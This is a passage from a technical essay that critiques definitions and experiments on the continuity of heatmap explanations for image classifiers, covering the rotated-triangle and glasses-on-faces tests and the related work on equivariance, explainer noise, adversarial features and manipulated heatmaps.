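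LIME shows the contradiction most clearly. Its heatmap stayed the same at every angle, as the slogan seems to recommend, but Huang and colleagues count this as a failure. It may well be one, since a heatmap that marks particular pixels should move when the triangle does. But an explanation in words would also fail under Definition 1. "It has three straight sides" is correct at every angle if that is what the classifier detects, yet it fails because its distance from the starting explanation is always zero.

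The contrast series has a similar difficulty. A good classifier should recognise a triangle until it is almost invisible, so there is no obvious reason why the explanation must start changing at the first step. Grad-CAM's 0.999 may only reflect the shrinking values in the network's feature maps as the picture loses contrast, unless the software rescales each heatmap.

Rotation also returns an equilateral triangle to its original appearance after 120 degrees, not after 60 as Huang and colleagues write. At 60 degrees it is upside down. If a heatmap turned with the triangle, its distance from the first heatmap would therefore grow for 60 degrees and shrink over the next 60. Huang and colleagues computed their coefficients for the first 30 degrees because the distances should increase over that range. That cut-off would be right if the image returned after 60 degrees, so the mistake probably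 led them to leave out half of the usable range.

The 120-degree rotation could have served as a control, because it reproduces the first picture apart from small errors in drawing it on a pixel grid. Any other difference between the two heatmaps must come from the explainer's random sampling.

### Explanations that stay fixed or move with the input

Metrics for continuity differ mainly in how they define "similar instances", according to an online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Huang and colleagues define similarity by a human concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from the classifier. They ask how a faithful explanation should behave under transformations that leave the classifier's output exactly unchanged.

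Write g·x for the input x after a transformation g, such as a rotation. The classifier is *invariant* if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the chosen set and every input. An explanation e can respect this symmetry in two ways:

invariance: e(g·x) = e(x)

equivariance: e(g·x) = g·e(x)

An explanation that names concepts or lists the most influential training examples should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the image is rotated. A heatmap should be equivariant, meaning that it rotates with the image. If it highlights the triangle's corners, it should highlight the same corners in their new positions after the rotation.

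Crabbé and van der Schaar turn each equation into a score by comparing its two sides for every transformation and averaging the similarities. For heatmaps they use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heatmaps have the same pattern. A heatmap that turns exactly with the triangle scores 1 for equivariance. LIME's motionless heatmap would score less than 1, unless its highlighted area looked the same at every angle.

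They prove that some explainers are equivariant under certain conditions. The gradient is the simplest case. Suppose the transformation only rearranges pixels, so that a permutation matrix P represents it, and f(Px) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides gives

Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x).

For a permutation matrix, PPᵀ is the identity, so multiplying by P gives ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x), which means the gradient at the rearranged image is the rearranged gradient. For explainers that compare the input with a reference, the transformation must also leave the reference unchanged. Gradient SHAP uses random references, so it can fail. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy exactly the same probability, but the Gradient SHAP heatmap changes in a way that doesn't follow the transformation.

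In a rotation series, the proof applies only to quarter turns of a square image, because a one-degree turn blends neighbouring pixels instead of rearranging them. More seriously, the classifier must be invariant to rotation, and ordinary convolutional networks are not. If the shape classifier recognises an upright triangle by its flat base and a tilted one by its corners, a correct heatmap should not simply turn with the triangle. Comparing the classifier's confidence at each angle would be a first check, but it could be equally confident at every angle and still rely on different features.

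Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that an explainer that is robust on an invariant model may not be robust on an approximately invariant one. They trained image classifiers whose architecture favours invariance to rotations and reflections without guaranteeing it. During training, the outputs remained almost invariant, but the gradients lost their equivariance. Networks trained on randomly shifted heart recordings and pictures of clothes also had nearly invariant outputs, but their attributions showed a marked loss of equivariance.

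The derivation for the gradient shows how this can happen. If f(Px) = f(x) + r(x), where r is a small error, then ∇f(Px) = P(∇f(x) + ∇r(x)). A small error can still have a steep slope. For one feature, r = 0.001 · sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. As with the max classifier, the gradient changes although the output hardly does, and the new gradient is still correct. A low equivariance score is therefore clear evidence against the explainer only when the classifier is exactly invariant.

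The circle-to-triangle series falls outside this approach, because its two ends belong to different classes and a classifier that gave both the same output would be useless. Judging the heatmaps for this series requires knowing how the classifier's confidence changes along it. Huang and colleagues include this change in the definition for their experiment on faces.

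## Glasses added to a face: a classifier that departs from the concept

In the test with circles and triangles, Huang and colleagues assume that the classifier's output follows the shape. They drop this assumption in their second experiment, on faces, and concede that Definition 1 contradicts correctness when the assumption doesn't hold. Suppose a classifier becomes less confident of glasses for a while as more of the frame appears. A correct heatmap may then move back toward the heatmap for the bare face, which would count against the explainer under Definition 1.

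Their repair is to compare the explanation with the classifier's confidence instead of with the amount of the human concept.

### Definitions 2 to 4

Definition 2 describes the series of images. It starts from an image x0 with meaning A, here "without glasses", and a setting θ that runs from A to B, "with glasses". A fixed procedure turns x0 and the setting θi into the image xi. An ideal perceiver H, who never misjudges what an image shows, gives A and B probabilities that add up to 1. For any two images, the definition requires

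θi > θj ⇒ P(H(xi) = B) > P(H(xj) = B).

Every increase in the setting must therefore make the ideal perceiver more inclined to see glasses.

Definition 3 applies the same condition to the classifier M:

θi > θj ⇒ P(M(xi) = B) > P(M(xj) = B).

If this holds for every pair of images, the classifier is semantically continuous on that series. Its confidence can jump from 0.05 to 0.95 in one step, but it must increase at every step.

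Definition 4 concerns the explainer. Write PB(x) for the classifier's confidence that x shows glasses, E(x) for the heatmap and D for the distance between two heatmaps. For any two images xs and xt,

PB(xs) > PB(xt) ⇒ D(E(xs), E(x0)) > D(E(xt), E(x0)).

Under this inequality, if the classifier is more confident of glasses in one image than in another, the first image's heatmap must also be further from the starting heatmap. The setting θ doesn't appear in the inequality, and Huang and colleagues point out that they assume nothing about which image has the higher setting. This avoids the contradiction with correctness, but it also means that the human concept serves only to choose the images. Anyone could check the same inequality on unrelated photographs, so it is doubtful that it still tests *semantic* continuity.

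### A series in which the confidence falls back

A made-up series of five images shows the difference between the two definitions. The classifier uses only the region around the eyes. In the third image, the half-drawn glasses frame happens to merge with the shadow under the brow, so the classifier's confidence drops.

| Frame drawn | Confidence | Distance from first heatmap, explainer that follows the confidence | Distance from first heatmap, explainer that follows the frame |
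|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The explainer in the third column scores the eye region as the classifier's confidence for the current image minus its confidence for the first face, and scores everything else zero. This attribution is correct because the classifier uses only the eye region. But the explainer fails Definition 1, even with the definition's misprint corrected, because the third image has more frame than the second, yet its heatmap is only 0.05 from the first face's heatmap, while the second image's is 0.15 from it.

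The explainer that follows the confidence passes Definition 4. Its distances rise with the confidence: at confidences of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, they are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. The explainer in the last column has the opposite result. It passes Definition 1 but fails Definition 4, because its heatmap keeps moving away while the confidence falls. Kendall's coefficient for the explainer that follows the confidence is 0.8 against the frame and 1 against the confidence. For the other explainer, it is 1 against the frame and 0.8 against the confidence.

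So the repair works in the case it was made for. But an explainer that put the same scores on a patch of hair would have the same distances, so it would also pass Definition 4, even though it would be completely wrong about what the classifier uses.

Definition 4 differs from the corrected Definition 1 only where the confidence falls or stays exactly the same from one step to the next. If the confidence rises at every step, however unevenly, sorting the images by confidence gives the same order as sorting them by setting, so the two definitions have the same requirements.

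In the face example, the classifier's confidence leaps at the ninth image. If the confidence is constant on either side of the leap, a heatmap that changes only at the leap satisfies Definition 4. If the confidence instead creeps from 0.050 to 0.051 over the first eight images, the same heatmap violates Definition 4, because it should have moved further from its starting point at each of those steps. Only the order of the confidences matters, so the heatmap must move further whether the confidences differ by 0.0001 or by 0.9.

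Definition 4 is also impossible to satisfy if the confidence ever drops below its starting value. Suppose the first three confidences are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35. Since 0.30 is more than 0.10, Definition 4 requires the first heatmap's distance from itself, which is zero, to be greater than the second heatmap's distance from the first. Leaving out the starting image doesn't help the explainer that follows the confidence. Its distances for the other two images are 0.20 and 0.05, but Definition 4 requires the image with confidence 0.35 to have the larger distance.

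Here Definition 4 itself contradicts correctness. Sorting the images by the absolute difference between their confidence and the starting confidence would fix this. Huang and colleagues may have done so in practice, because they correlate the heatmap distances with "confidence changes", the differences in confidence from the starting image. If they used absolute differences, they tested a better condition than the one they wrote down.

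### The 1,008 faces

Huang and colleagues wanted images that satisfy Definition 2 but make it hard for a strong classifier to satisfy Definition 3. They generated 1,000 training faces with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, half with glasses and half without, and removed the unrealistic ones by hand. For testing, they used two other generative methods, InterFaceGAN and SEGA, which can change one attribute of a face gradually while trying to keep the rest the same.

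The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, trained from scratch for about 20 epochs (passes through the training data). It classified all 100 test images correctly. Then 48 of the test faces without glasses were each moved toward "with glasses" in twenty equal steps, which gave 48 × 21 = 1,008 images, including the starting faces.

The classifier had a perfect test score, but it misclassified some of the altered faces. Huang and colleagues discuss four series in detail, one for each combination of what the last image shows and how the classifier labels it. In two of them, the classifier labels the last image incorrectly.

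For each series, they compared the changes in confidence with each heatmap's distance from the starting heatmap. The table gives Kendall's coefficient, which fits Definition 4 best because both depend only on order. "n.s." means the correlation was not significant at the 5% level.

| Series | Distance | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Wasserstein | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.716 |
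| | Mean squared deviation | 0.863 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.758 |
| False positive | Wasserstein | 0.600 | n.s. | 0.923 | n.s. |
| | Mean squared deviation | 0.779 | n.s. | 0.923 | n.s. |
| False negative | Wasserstein | 0.884 | n.s. | 0.808 | 0.886 |
| | Mean squared deviation | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.795 | 0.884 |
| True negative | Wasserstein | n.s. | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| | Mean squared deviation | n.s. | 0.617 | 0.847 | 0.695 |

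No coefficient reaches 1, so no explainer strictly satisfied Definition 4 in any series, unless some confidences were exactly tied. Huang and colleagues instead treat the coefficients as degrees of continuity.

Most of the Kendall coefficients for RISE and KernelSHAP are possible for 20 images (190 pairs) without ties but impossible for 21, so the calculations probably exclude the starting image. This is sensible because its distance from itself is always zero. With only 20 images, a coefficient is significant from about 0.33 upward, so "n.s." doesn't mean that the correlation was zero.

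### What the heatmaps showed

In the true positive series, glasses appear and the classifier detects them. The dark areas in the RISE and KernelSHAP heatmaps darken and concentrate on the glasses, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps also reflect the rising confidence. LIME's distances fluctuate a lot. This series is the easiest to explain but also the least informative, because if the confidence rose roughly steadily with the glasses, an explainer that tracked the glasses regardless of the classifier's output would have scored just as well.

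In the false positive, the classifier mistakes a frame without lenses for glasses. All four explainers highlight the brow and the bridge of the nose, where a frame would sit, and Huang and colleagues infer that the classifier relies heavily on the frame. They find all four heatmaps logical, but the coefficients differ widely. Grad-CAM has the highest Kendall coefficient in the experiment, 0.923, while LIME has no significant correlation by any of the three coefficients.

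Huang and colleagues notice that once the confidence settles, the Wasserstein distances for RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP become erratic, even though the heatmaps still look consistent.

In the false negative series, the classifier misses glasses that are present. RISE and KernelSHAP increasingly highlight the right eye, while Grad-CAM highlights the left cheek. LIME highlights the hair at first and both eyes later. Yet RISE, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM all have coefficients between 0.79 and 0.89, so the measure hardly distinguishes explanations that highlight an eye from those that highlight a cheek.

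Huang and colleagues think the cheek reasonably explains why the classifier went wrong. They may be right, since a classifier that relies on cheeks would miss glasses. But Grad-CAM could also be wrong about the cheek, and its coefficient would be the same either way. Huang and colleagues did not independently test correctness for any of the series, for example by covering the cheek and then the eye and recording how much the classifier's confidence changed each time.

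LIME's correlation here is significant under mean squared deviation (0.421) but not under the Wasserstein distance. Like the shape results, this suggests that the Wasserstein distance used here ignores position, so it misses the change when a highlight moves from the hair to the eyes.

The true negative is another frame without lenses, but this time the classifier doesn't classify it as glasses, and its confidence stays low and stable. KernelSHAP consistently highlights both eyebrows. LIME highlights the upper right of the image, with some fluctuation. RISE's heatmaps look random, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps mostly switch between two patterns.

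Grad-CAM nevertheless has the highest coefficient in this series. The full definition of continuity rules out a heatmap that switches between two patterns while the output hardly changes. But Definition 4 doesn't penalise the switch as long as the images with higher confidence get the pattern further from the start. If ten images had identical heatmaps in the nearer pattern, ten had identical heatmaps in the further one, and the second ten all had higher confidence than the first ten, Kendall's coefficient would be 0.73. Grad-CAM's coefficients of 0.807 and 0.847 are higher, so small variations within the two patterns must also have followed the order of the confidences.

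RISE's results for the same series show that a high Pearson correlation can mislead. Under the Wasserstein distance, its Pearson correlation is 0.897, but its Spearman correlation is 0.48 and its Kendall correlation isn't significant. This can happen when one or two images are far from the rest in both confidence and distance, because they largely determine the Pearson correlation and the order of the other images hardly affects it.

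### Why the two rankings differ

Judging the heatmaps by eye, Huang and colleagues rank KernelSHAP first for continuity and informativeness, followed by RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME. From the plots and coefficients, they conclude that Grad-CAM is "undoubtedly" the most continuous, followed by KernelSHAP, RISE and LIME. They think the two kinds of evidence mostly agree, but only LIME ranks the same in both.

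The visual ranking can't show which explainer is more correct, because heatmaps that highlight the eyes and brows look right to anyone who knows the task is about glasses.

The statistical ranking is also less clear than "undoubtedly" suggests. By Kendall's coefficient and mean squared deviation, RISE leads in the true positive series, KernelSHAP in the false negative, and Grad-CAM in the other two. The table for the true positive series may also contain an error, because KernelSHAP's Pearson coefficients, 0.716 and 0.758, are the same as its Kendall coefficients. Both numbers are possible Kendall values for 20 images, so the Pearson figures are probably the wrong ones.

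Grad-CAM leads only in the two series where, according to Huang and colleagues, the confidence settled or stayed stable. Its lead may have little to do with how well it reflects the classifier. Grad-CAM is the only one of the four methods that doesn't draw random samples. Where the confidence is nearly flat, the real changes in the other three methods' heatmaps may be smaller than the sampling noise, and the noise would then determine the order of the distances.

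The effect can be large. Suppose the confidence rises over the first five of the twenty images and then barely rises over the other fifteen. A sampling explainer correctly orders the 85 pairs that include at least one of the first five images. It orders the remaining 105 pairs at random, so they cancel on average. Its expected Kendall coefficient is therefore 85/190, or about 0.45, though it would be 1 without the noise.

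The amount of noise depends on the explainer and the number of samples. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several explainers 50 times per instance, on 50 instances from each of four tabular datasets. They estimated the distribution of each feature's scores over the runs and treated the ranking of two features as reliable if their distributions overlapped little.

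On two datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large sample size. On the other two, the scores overlapped more, especially among the less important features. LIME was generally less stable than SHAP. For a random forest classifier, the reliable part of LIME's ranking was never as long as SHAP's on the first two datasets, and was at least as long for only 36% and 16% of instances on the other two.

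These are tables with a modest number of columns, so the figures don't transfer to heatmaps. But a heatmap may contain thousands of pixels that hardly matter to the output, and mean squared deviation gives each of them the same weight as the pixels on the glasses, so noise in the unimportant pixels could add up. Huang and colleagues could have measured this noise by running each explainer several times on the starting image. The distances between those heatmaps would show how much the heatmaps vary when neither the face nor the classifier has changed.

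Noise doesn't explain all the results in the false positive series. Under mean squared deviation, RISE has a Spearman coefficient of 0.923, so its distances kept roughly the right order, but its Pearson coefficient isn't significant. This could happen if the confidence jumped very early and then rose slowly. For example, if the twenty heatmaps moved away from the start in equal steps and the confidence jumped just after the first, Spearman's coefficient would be 1 and Pearson's only about 0.38, too low to be significant with twenty images.

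Using the logit, the score before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, would make such a plateau easier to read. A rise in confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999 is almost invisible, but the logit goes from 6.9 to 9.2. This could change Pearson's coefficient substantially, but not Kendall's or Spearman's, because the logits are in the same order as the confidences.

The significance tests also need care because they treat the twenty images as independent observations, although neighbouring images in a series are almost identical. Two curves that each drift slowly in one direction will often have a "significant" correlation even if they are unrelated. Each set of coefficients also comes from a single face, with only one face for each outcome, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM would have led on another false positive.

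### Equal confidence on different grounds

Even without noise, confidence would not fully show what a correct explanation should do, because a classifier can reach the same confidence for different reasons.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, two years before the glasses experiment. A network can give two inputs the same label through what they call different logic paths, for instance by activating different neurons. They argue that the explanation should change wherever the model's behaviour differs. In their example, a small two-layer network puts an input and all its slightly altered copies in the same class, but its internal representations of some copies are far from the original's and close to those of the other class.

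They propose three measures of instability. Each divides the relative change in the explanation by a change in something else: the input, the network's internal representation or the logits. The version for logits is

max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where e is the explanation, h gives the logits and x′ runs over neighbouring inputs with the same predicted class. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.

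Unlike Definition 4, this ratio grows when the explanation changes a lot and the output changes only a little, so it would detect Grad-CAM's switching in the true negative series. But it would also penalize a correct explainer if the classifier had switched from one set of reasons to another without changing its logits, because the denominator would be at its minimum and the ratio would be very large.

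The version that uses the internal representation is meant for this case. If the representation changed as much as the heatmap did, the ratio stays moderate. Applying it to the ResNet could show whether Grad-CAM's two patterns correspond to two internal states. This version is also imperfect, since a representation can change in ways that don't affect the last layer's output.

Continuity tests on other kinds of data have the same limit. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) measures how explanations change when a document is slightly reworded, and discards any rewording that flips the detector's label. It warns that a shared label is only a proxy for whether the detector treats two documents similarly. The detector gives some rewordings the same label as the original but processes them so differently that a faithful explanation has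 to change. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites earlier work in which imperceptible changes to an image drastically altered its heatmap but left the top prediction unchanged. In such cases, the constant label can't show whether the explainer failed or the basis for the network's prediction changed.

Confidence is a finer proxy than the label, but it too can stay constant while the explanation changes. On the constructed max classifier, the Shapley values of frame and brow change as soon as the frame begins to appear, while the confidence stays at 0.6 until 60% of the frame has appeared. The sum of the absolute differences between these Shapley values and their starting values equals the share of the frame that has appeared.

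This drift fully satisfies Definition 4, which places no constraint on images with equal confidence. But it lowers the tie-corrected version of Kendall's coefficient, which is 0.81 for twenty evenly spaced images. Someone who compares coefficients would therefore rank this explainer below one whose explanations stayed the same for the first twelve images.

The opposite problem occurs on the same classifier once the frame's value exceeds the brow's. The frame alone then decides the output, and the gradient is (1, 0) for every image. The confidence keeps rising, but the grounds for it don't change, so a constant gradient is correct. The gradient fails Definition 4 because it doesn't change, and the gradient of a linear model would fail for the same reason.

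The same could happen with a real heatmap. If the classifier's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because the frame gets darker, "the dark line across the eyes" correctly explains both outputs. A heatmap can still satisfy Definition 4 if its scores grow with the output, but it may not if the software rescales it to the same maximum each time, even though it shows the right place throughout.

Another objection is that a network's output may not be a good measure of its confidence. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) acknowledges that the output may be unreliable, but accepts it as a good enough proxy for comparing several examples from one algorithm. The objection matters if someone reads an output of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the face has glasses, but it matters much less for Definition 4, because a correct explanation has to account for the classifier's output whether or not it is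 well calibrated.

### The image generator as judge

Definition 2 requires a perfect perceiver, which nobody has. Huang and colleagues use the generative model both to make the images and to substitute for this perceiver, so a higher setting counts as more glasses by definition.

Most people would see no glasses on a face with a twentieth of a frame, and they would be as sure of the glasses at step 18 as at step 19. Their probability of "with glasses" would be flat at both ends of the series, whereas Definition 2 requires it to rise at every step. A classifier that behaved exactly like a person would therefore fail Definition 3.

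The faces without lenses raise a more practical difficulty, because a human observer may not see glasses where the generator was set to add them. Huang and colleagues inspected the generated series and discarded those with an unreliable final image, but they deliberately kept several in which Definition 2 doesn't hold for a human observer. The two series with empty frames are presumably among these. In both, the generator's setting reaches "with glasses", so by that setting the classifier was right in the false positive series and wrong in the true negative one. The names of the two series follow the human judgment instead.

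Many people would call an empty frame a pair of glasses. The training images had only the labels "with glasses" and "without glasses", and if none showed an empty frame, they did not determine which label a face with one should get. The classifier's different answers for the two faces may reflect an unclear concept as much as a mistake.

The setting may also change more than the glasses. If the generator darkened the eyebrows along with the frame, a classifier that relied on eyebrows would become more confident as the setting increased. KernelSHAP's emphasis on the eyebrows in the true negative series could then be correct, but it would reflect the generator's changes as well as the classifier's behavior. Comparing the eyebrows in the first and last images would be a useful first check, and pasting the same frame onto the original face by hand would be a stronger test.

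### Related tests since 2024

Huang and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. No published work appears to have applied or criticised it since then. For instance, the 2026 paper by Conti and colleagues surveys earlier stability measures, including those of Agarwal and colleagues, but does not cover semantic continuity. The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues applies the term "continuity" to ordinary changes that ideally leave the model's behaviour unchanged and to deliberate attempts to manipulate the explanation. Neither category includes a series of images that takes a face from one class to the other.

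*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) applies a simpler test to networks that locate the tip of a growing crack in metal. The measured displacements around a crack change smoothly over time, so the test compares each heatmap with the next one and averages the similarities. This avoids the dependence on a single starting heatmap, and it would detect Grad-CAM's switches between two patterns. But the score doesn't take the network's output into account, so it drops even when a correct heatmap jumps because the output jumped. Averaging can also hide a jump. If eighteen comparisons have a similarity of 0.98 and one has 0.20, the average is still 0.94.

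*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses a criterion that reverses the requirement of Definition 1. It examines what language models report about their own state, such as being uncertain. The experimenters change only what the context suggests, not the task. For example, a model might use a tool that is described as boosting confidence but does nothing. If the model then reports higher confidence, the paper counts the report as unfaithful because it reflects the tool's description rather than the model's actual state.

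By that standard, a heatmap that changed at the same pace as the glasses while nothing changed in the classifier would be unfaithful, even though it would fully satisfy Definition 1. The standard is easier to apply to the language models because the experimenters know that the tool does nothing. With the faces, every step changes the pixels, and the ResNet may not be using the same pixels as before even if its confidence stays constant.

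## Image classifiers that rely on features people cannot see

In the glasses experiment, every step along the path visibly changed the picture. An adversarial attack produces a more extreme mismatch because it changes the classifier's label while the picture looks the same to a person.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples come from patterns in the images that predict the label but that people can't see. Earlier work tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations.

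In a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, f(x) measures how strongly some pattern occurs in image x. The pattern is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change permitted to every image. A pattern that is useful but not robust helps a classifier on ordinary photographs but not on images changed in this way.

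To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new target class for each training image. They altered each image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then replaced the correct label with the target. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

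| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing because if every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify the dogs in the test set as cats. It can reach 43.7% only by learning something else. With random targets, the visible features should be almost useless, though Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that got a little accuracy from them.

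Researchers made new versions of training images by starting from unrelated images and adjusting the pixels until an attack-resistant network represented each one internally much as it represented the original training image. A network trained on these new images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal photographs and under attack. The choice of training images can therefore make a classifier more resistant, even when the training procedure does nothing to encourage resistance.

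Neither experiment measures how much an ordinary classifier relies on invisible patterns when it classifies a particular photograph. But Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers use such patterns, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. They add that methods that make heatmaps look more sensible to people hide features the classifier uses. Relying on invisible patterns is worse than the husky classifier's reliance on snow, because people can see snow.

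Researchers disagree about how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some are entangled with robust features, and argues that they may be more interpretable than they appear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that, for most of the adversarial images tested, people did well above chance at guessing which label a computer would give. But choosing the right label from a list is much easier than seeing what the classifier responds to, so this doesn't show that a heatmap of the pattern would mean anything to them.

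### Heatmaps that move while the prediction stays

Under the full definition of continuity, an explanation may change when an attack changes the prediction. An attack can also change the explanation without changing the prediction, and this violates continuity.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked explanations of 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass, and a third drew the heatmap to a chosen region, in one picture from a truck to a cloud above it. The classifier's labels never changed, and its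 confidence did not change significantly.

Even random changes of plus or minus 8 left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. This measure is strict because a highlight that shifts by one pixel can lose many of its pixels from the top 1,000 while looking the same to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heatmaps. The deliberate attacks did substantially alter it, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

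Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap match a target of their choice. They adjusted the pixels to minimise

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the heatmap, h* the target heatmap, g the network's outputs for all classes, and γ a weight. The first term draws the heatmap toward the target and the second holds the outputs in place.

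In a test of six explainers, including the gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 100 random images per explainer were altered to change their heatmaps. One picture of a dog got the heatmap of a picture of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the classifier's outputs was on the order of 0.001. For all six explainers, the heatmap could therefore change even when the classifier's confidence stayed nearly constant.

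### Why curvature matters

The inputs that give a classifier the same output form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output.

The max classifier, whose output is the larger of the frame and brow values, is the extreme case. The inputs with output 0.6 form two lines that meet at a right angle at (0.6, 0.6). The inputs (0.59, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.59) lie on either side of this corner and both have output 0.60, but their gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

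Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in a smooth network whose gradient never gets too close to zero, the gradient scaled to length 1 changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. If we round the corner into a quarter circle of radius 0.01, its curvature is 1/0.01 = 100 and its length is about 0.0157, so the bound is 1.57. The scaled gradient actually changes by 1.41, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

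Networks built from ReLUs have many such corners. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that their output is piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders. The same paper counts Grad-CAM among the explainers that the two attack papers manipulated, but neither attack paper lists it among its tests.

Ghorbani and colleagues also stress the number of inputs. They consider a classifier g(w·x), which applies a curved function g to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the weight vector w has length 1 and its n entries are equal in size, changing every input by a small amount ε in the right direction changes the sum by ε√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changing each by 0.001 can change the sum by 0.39.

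However, this example can't explain why a highlight moves. The gradient is g′(w·x) · w, so all its scores grow or shrink by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each heatmap to a fixed total, which would make this classifier's heatmap constant. A highlight can only move if the output starts to depend on different parts of the network, as when the max classifier switches from the brow to the frame.

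### Whether the moved heatmap is an error

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the explanations before and after the attack to the network's fragility, not to the explainer. Both times, the gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is to small changes at one exact input.

This defence is right for the gradient, and anyone can test it by changing a pixel slightly and watching the output. But it only covers how the output responds to small changes. A doctor who takes the heatmap to show which part of a scan led to the diagnosis would get different answers for two scans that look the same and have the same diagnosis. The defence is also harder to make for LRP, because LRP scores depend on the chosen propagation rule and don't predict the effect of a small change as directly.

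A change in a heatmap is the explainer's error when the explainer's procedure causes it. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that slight noise on images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's probability but changed LIME's explanations considerably. The paper attributes this to LIME's use of a small number of superpixels. If the noise changes the boundaries between superpixels, or moves a superpixel past the cut-off for inclusion, the explanation can change although the classifier treats both images alike. Rerunning LIME on the noisy image with the original superpixels would show how much of the change remains.

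### Training a smoother classifier

If the network is the fragile part, one remedy is to change the network. (The other, averaging the explanations, leaves it as it is.)

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. If its size never exceeds H, the gradient changes by at most H times the length of the path between two inputs. They reduce H in three ways: they penalise large weights, penalise the Hessian directly, and replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus,

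(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)),

whose second derivative is at most β/4. In tests on CIFAR-10, all three made the gradient heatmaps steadier under noise, and combining them worked best.

Rounding the max classifier in this way with β = 100 gives a gradient that goes from about (0.27, 0.73) at t = 0.59 to (0.73, 0.27) at t = 0.61. With β = 1, the gradient stays within 0.003 of (0.5, 0.5) at both points, but the output rises by 0.26 as the first 60% of the frame appears, whereas the original output stays constant. The steady gradient is correct for a different classifier, one that always takes account of both features. A real network can adjust its weights during training, so only a test can show how much the change reduces accuracy.

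Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*, put the requirement into the training objective. Their "semantic continuity" concerns the classifier's output, and it requires the output to change little when the meaning of an image changes little. They add to the usual training loss the term

α · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²,

where F gives the logits, x′ is a copy of the image x with the same meaning, and α sets the weight. The copy may have a different brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, or it may come from an adversarial attack. They combined this constraint with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. The ImageNet results were:

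| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.42% | 0.49% |
| With the constraint | 72.01% | 0.94% |
| Adversarial | 55.43% | 8.25% |
| Adversarial, with the constraint | 50.66% | 32.55% |

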